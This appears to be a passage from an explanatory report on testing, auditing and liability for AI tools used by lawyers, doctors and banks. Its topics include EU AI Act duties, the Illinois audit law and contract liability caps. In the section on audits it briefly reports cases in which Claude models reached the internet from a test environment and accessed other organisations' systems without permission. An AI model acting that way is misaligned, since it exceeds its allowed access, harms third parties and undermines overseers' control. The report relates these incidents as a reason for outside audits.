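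Statistical tests can also detect whether a company is running a different model from the one it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 services that offered Meta's open Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services differed by more than chance would explain. A host might, for example, compress a model to save money or run it with different settings.

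Nobody outside the supplier has a reference copy of a closed model, but a firm can save several answers to each question on the day of its main test and compare later answers with those. If the later answers differ, the firm knows something has changed, but it still has to mark them to find out whether they are worse.

### What suppliers disclose

Testing would be easier if suppliers explained more about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as the sources of their training data and how they monitor a model after release. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

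The average fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators, replaced others and scored four companies for the first time. There is clearer evidence that companies became less cooperative. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about their own practices fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic.

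Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. Companies that publish their models' weights scored higher on average than those that don't, but publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about everything else. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights and scored only 32 and 26.

Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. A law firm can't use it to estimate how many memos will be wrong. It is more useful as a list of questions to ask before signing a contract, such as how the supplier monitors problems after release and whether it will tell customers what it finds.

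### What outside auditors will examine

Governments have started to require or request outside scrutiny of the largest suppliers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also request more than the ability to query a model, including access to its source code. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed to let outside evaluators test their most advanced models, with some exceptions.

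The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to make large AI developers hire independent auditors. It applies to developers of the most advanced models if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and the auditors must check each year whether the company is complying. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties don't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

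The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour.
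2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

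The accord appoints no common auditor and doesn't specify how to test the controls, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the deal's weakness a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai's firm sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest, but the concern is reasonable. If a company can choose its auditor and there are no common standards, it may prefer one that asks for less access.

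### What these audits mean for a lawyer or a doctor

Even a rigorous audit of this kind will reveal little about routine mistakes. Illinois requires each large developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The accord focuses on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could correctly find that a supplier controls all these risks well even if its model gets the deadline for suing a builder wrong in one memo out of ten, because the auditor would have no reason to check the deadline.

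According to LegiScan's summary, developers in Illinois must publish a report before they release a new or substantially modified model. Firms could benefit indirectly by using these reports to decide when to retest. However, a supplier may not consider a small update substantial, and the Illinois law doesn't cover changes that Thomson Reuters makes to its own product.

Audits of unintended behaviour are also relevant to firms that use agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. A law firm that lets an agent open client files has good reason to care whether the supplier can prevent such access. An outside auditor can help because such behaviour may be too rare to appear in the firm's own 300 memos, and the auditor can look at the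 supplier's internal records.

Professionals will have to organise their own tests for ordinary errors, but they can share the cost. The test on nearly 1,100 memos described earlier would cost one firm about $55,000, but ten firms marking 110 memos each would pay only about $5,500 apiece. The firms would have to do the same kind of work with the same version of the tool, and finish before the supplier changed it. They should also compare their results before combining them, because Epic's new model performed quite differently at each of the four health systems that tested it.

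## Who answers for an error

A firm that tests its tool and checks the output will still sometimes pass on a wrong answer, and someone has to bear the loss. Suppose the litigator relies on a memo that wrongly lists the deadline for suing the builder as six years instead of four. Her client waits until the fifth year and loses a claim worth $400,000.

### One wrong deadline

| | What it could have done | What it knew | What it may lose |
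|---|---|---|---|
| Litigator | Read the statute, for perhaps $50 of her time | The client's facts, and that the tool makes mistakes | Her reputation and possibly her licence |
| Law firm | Test the tool on deadlines and give her time to check | Her workload and its own test results | Damages, less what its insurer pays |
| Thomson Reuters | Have software compare each deadline with the statute | Its own tests and other customers' complaints | Sales, and damages up to the limit in its contract |
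| Anthropic | Train a model that makes fewer such mistakes | General test results, but nothing about this client | Very little |

The client bears any loss it can't recover from the others. To win a malpractice suit in an American court, the client usually has to prove both that the litigator was careless and that it would otherwise have won against the builder. It may therefore lose even if everyone agrees that the memo was wrong.

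In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For this one memo, that is the litigator. That can change when many firms use the same product. Checking the deadline in 10,000 memos a year at $50 each would cost lawyers $500,000. If Thomson Reuters could build an equally good automatic check for $100,000, it could prevent the error more cheaply. But the software would have no record of the builder's signed agreement to extend the deadline, so the litigator would still have to compare the memo with the facts.

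### The duty to verify

The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adapted for their own lawyers, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do, though they don't have to become experts in the technology. They may not leave professional judgment to the tool. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities decide whom to discipline.

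How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This fits the checking rule, but the opinion doesn't specify how many contracts to test. If she checked 30 summaries and found no errors, the tool's true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

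The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, took a similar position in 2024. It said that a doctor who uses AI is responsible for how she responds to its recommendations and should be able to explain why she followed or rejected them. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance asking hospitals to test AI tools locally, monitor them and report safety problems.

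The threat of a lawsuit can push doctors towards accepting an AI tool's advice. Bernstein and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) asked American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist worked without AI, and 73% did when an AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed. If real juries react the same way, a doctor who is usually right to overrule a tool may still find it legally safer to follow it.

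The international standard on managing the quality of an audit, ISA 220 (Revised), warns unusually explicitly that automation bias can distort an auditor's judgment, and it leaves overall responsibility with the partner in charge. But in June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council reported that the country's six largest audit firms, whose partners bear that responsibility, did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

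### What the contracts promise

Product makers and suppliers use contracts to leave most of the loss with their customers. In its terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI tells them not to treat its output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice, and limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's standard commercial terms also make customers responsible for evaluating outputs, and cap the company's liability at a year's fees. Thomson Reuters' general terms for American customers use a similar cap, based on what the customer owes for the product in question.

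If the litigator's firm had paid $30,000 for CoCounsel that year, it could recover at most 7.5% of the $400,000 under such a cap. It would first have to show that Thomson Reuters had broken the contract, which is difficult when the terms don't promise accurate output. The firm's contract for CoCounsel is with Thomson Reuters, so the firm can't use it to claim against Anthropic. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

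OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers a standard indemnity, a promise to cover claims by outsiders that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, such as copyright. It doesn't cover a client's lawsuit over wrong advice.

The suppliers have a reasonable argument for this difference. They choose their training data and can filter out copied text, but they don't know whether a customer will use an answer in a private email or a $400,000 lawsuit. If 2% of memos contained a serious error costing $20,000, a supplier that covered every loss would need to charge about $400 more per memo to a firm that never checks, and $40 more to one whose checks catch 90% of errors. The supplier can't easily tell the two firms apart, and full cover would give both less reason to check.

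That argument supports some limit on liability, but not necessarily one as low as a year's fees. A supplier that pays almost nothing for a recurring error has less reason to fix it. Competition gives it some reason to do so, provided customers can find out which products make fewer mistakes.

### Whether the signer should bear it all

Critics say it is unfair to hold the signer fully responsible, because people deserve blame only for what they could have known and avoided. The litigator can't inspect Claude, didn't choose CoCounsel, and may have a manager who expects twice as many memos now that she has it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they barely control fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

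The arrangement may also be ineffective. Punishing people after an error doesn't give them more time to check, and rare errors are hard to notice even for people looking for them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that a human overseer can make a bad tool look acceptable. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show that people can oversee it before adopting it.

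Those who hold the signer responsible reply that only she knows the case. Anthropic doesn't know when the builder finished work, and no outside test can show whether the usual rule applies to a particular client's facts. The signer can also refuse to sign. A signature is useful to clients and courts largely because it means someone has accepted this responsibility. If lawyers could defend an error by blaming the software, they would have less reason to check, and clients would find it harder to recover their losses.

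This reply is convincing for errors that a feasible check would reveal. The litigator can read a statute without access to Claude's weights, and the lawyers who filed invented cases could have searched for them. The reply is much weaker when an adequate check would take hours that the employer won't allow. A junior lawyer who refuses to sign may also lose her job. Under the ABA's model rules, she remains responsible even when following orders, unless her supervisor has reasonably resolved an arguable question of professional duty.

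The same rules place some responsibility on the employer. Under Opinion 512, managers should set clear policies on AI, train staff and supervise its use. A firm that forbids unverified memos but schedules only ten minutes for each does little to prevent errors. The professional should answer for skipping a check she had the time and knowledge to make. When she had neither, it makes more sense to blame the firm that set the workload and chose the tool. A solo lawyer has no separate firm to blame, but she can at least choose her own tools and deadlines.

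### Where courts and insurers have moved the loss

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong, and on the doubts of the journalist, who quickly established that the claim was false and never published it. The case concerned defamation, but such warnings could also count against a professional, since someone who has read them can hardly claim they had no reason to check the output.

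Two other American cases suggest that suppliers of AI tools and their components won't always escape liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. A federal judge decided in 2024 that he could sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used it, and in May 2025 she let applicants over 40 pursue age discrimination claims together. The same month, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, another federal judge allowed product liability claims to proceed against a chatbot company and against Google, as the alleged maker of a component. None of these rulings decided who was liable.

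The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and they can also claim against the maker of a defective component. A contract can't remove this right. The directive would help a patient injured by defective diagnostic software, but not the litigator's client, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

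Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, began offering optional wording that removes generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies cover risks such as injuries to visitors, so the wording has little effect on claims over bad legal advice, which a firm insures separately. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a more relevant exclusion, for professional liability policies among others. It applies to claims arising from any use of AI. A firm with that clause might have to pay the client's $400,000 itself.

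The existence of these clauses doesn't show how many firms have them. By contrast, in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from underperforming AI through a company called Armilla, which assesses the tool first. The policy pays when the tool performs worse than Armilla expected, so it helps if a tool gets worse but doesn't necessarily cover the errors of one that performs as expected.

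### The EU's duties on deployers

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Thomson Reuters would be the provider of CoCounsel, and Anthropic the provider of the model underneath.

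Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends on the system's purpose. National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered by the Act's Annex III. The annex also covers tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not the same tools when private lawyers use them. These rules therefore don't cover the litigator's memo, though they might cover a judge's.

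Under the Act, a deployer that gives a general AI system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider. A court that adopts an ordinary chatbot for legal research might then have to show that a model it can't inspect is accurate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's main duties for high-risk systems. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The duty to inform matters because a supplier usually doesn't hear what happened to the person affected.

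The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias). For most systems that identify people from a distance, such as facial recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

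Experiments on automation bias suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A provider can warn doctors about the bias, but the hospital decides how many cases each doctor gets.

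Article 26 doesn't specify that "necessary support" includes enough time to check, but it could help if regulators interpret it that way. A deployer could then breach the Act by giving an official 200 recommendations to approve in an hour, even if it had trained her well. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Inspectors would learn more from checking whether staff catch planted errors and how long they spend on each review than from a certificate that staff had completed a course.

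Most of these duties haven't started. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Systems covered by existing product safety laws, including many medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. An Annex III system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

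This exception could matter a lot for products built on rented models. Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool in 2027 and replaces its model in 2028. The Act defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the provider didn't foresee when it first assessed whether the system met the rules. An older tool may never have had such an assessment, so it isn't clear how regulators will treat the new model.

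### Suppliers that a whole sector needs

A bank can monitor its own use of AI, but it can't see how many other banks depend on the same supplier. In Britain, the Treasury can designate such suppliers as critical third parties if their failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. The regulators can demand information from them, assess their resilience and make rules for them, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

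The first four companies the Treasury designated as critical third parties, from 13 July 2026, were the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November, it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Google also makes AI models, but the Treasury designated its cloud company, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the oversight extends to its models.

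Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. In April, Breeden replied for the Bank of England that an AI supplier could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She said the evidence suggested that financial firms weren't yet using generative AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could grow quickly. After the first designations in July, the committee said the government might need to add specific AI firms as use expanded, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

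Use has expanded. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* reports that Barclays processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Claude, and that Anthropic counts the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 as customers. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meets the test. If Claude failed for a morning, Barclays staff might just answer emails late, whereas a failure in a payment system could stop people from being paid. The regulators need to know which tasks would stop at many banks at once, and they can't learn that from the number of customers.

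The EU has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that European regulators designated 19 companies, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that November 2025 list either.

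Even if Britain designated Anthropic as a critical third party, this would do little about wrong answers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits the oversight to the resilience of the services these companies provide to financial firms. If a model ran without interruption but misstated a lending rule to 50 banks, the error might not count as a disruption. The banks also remain responsible for managing their suppliers, so a customer who lost money through such a mistake would normally claim from the bank. The bank could then try to recover the money from the supplier, up to any limit in their contract.
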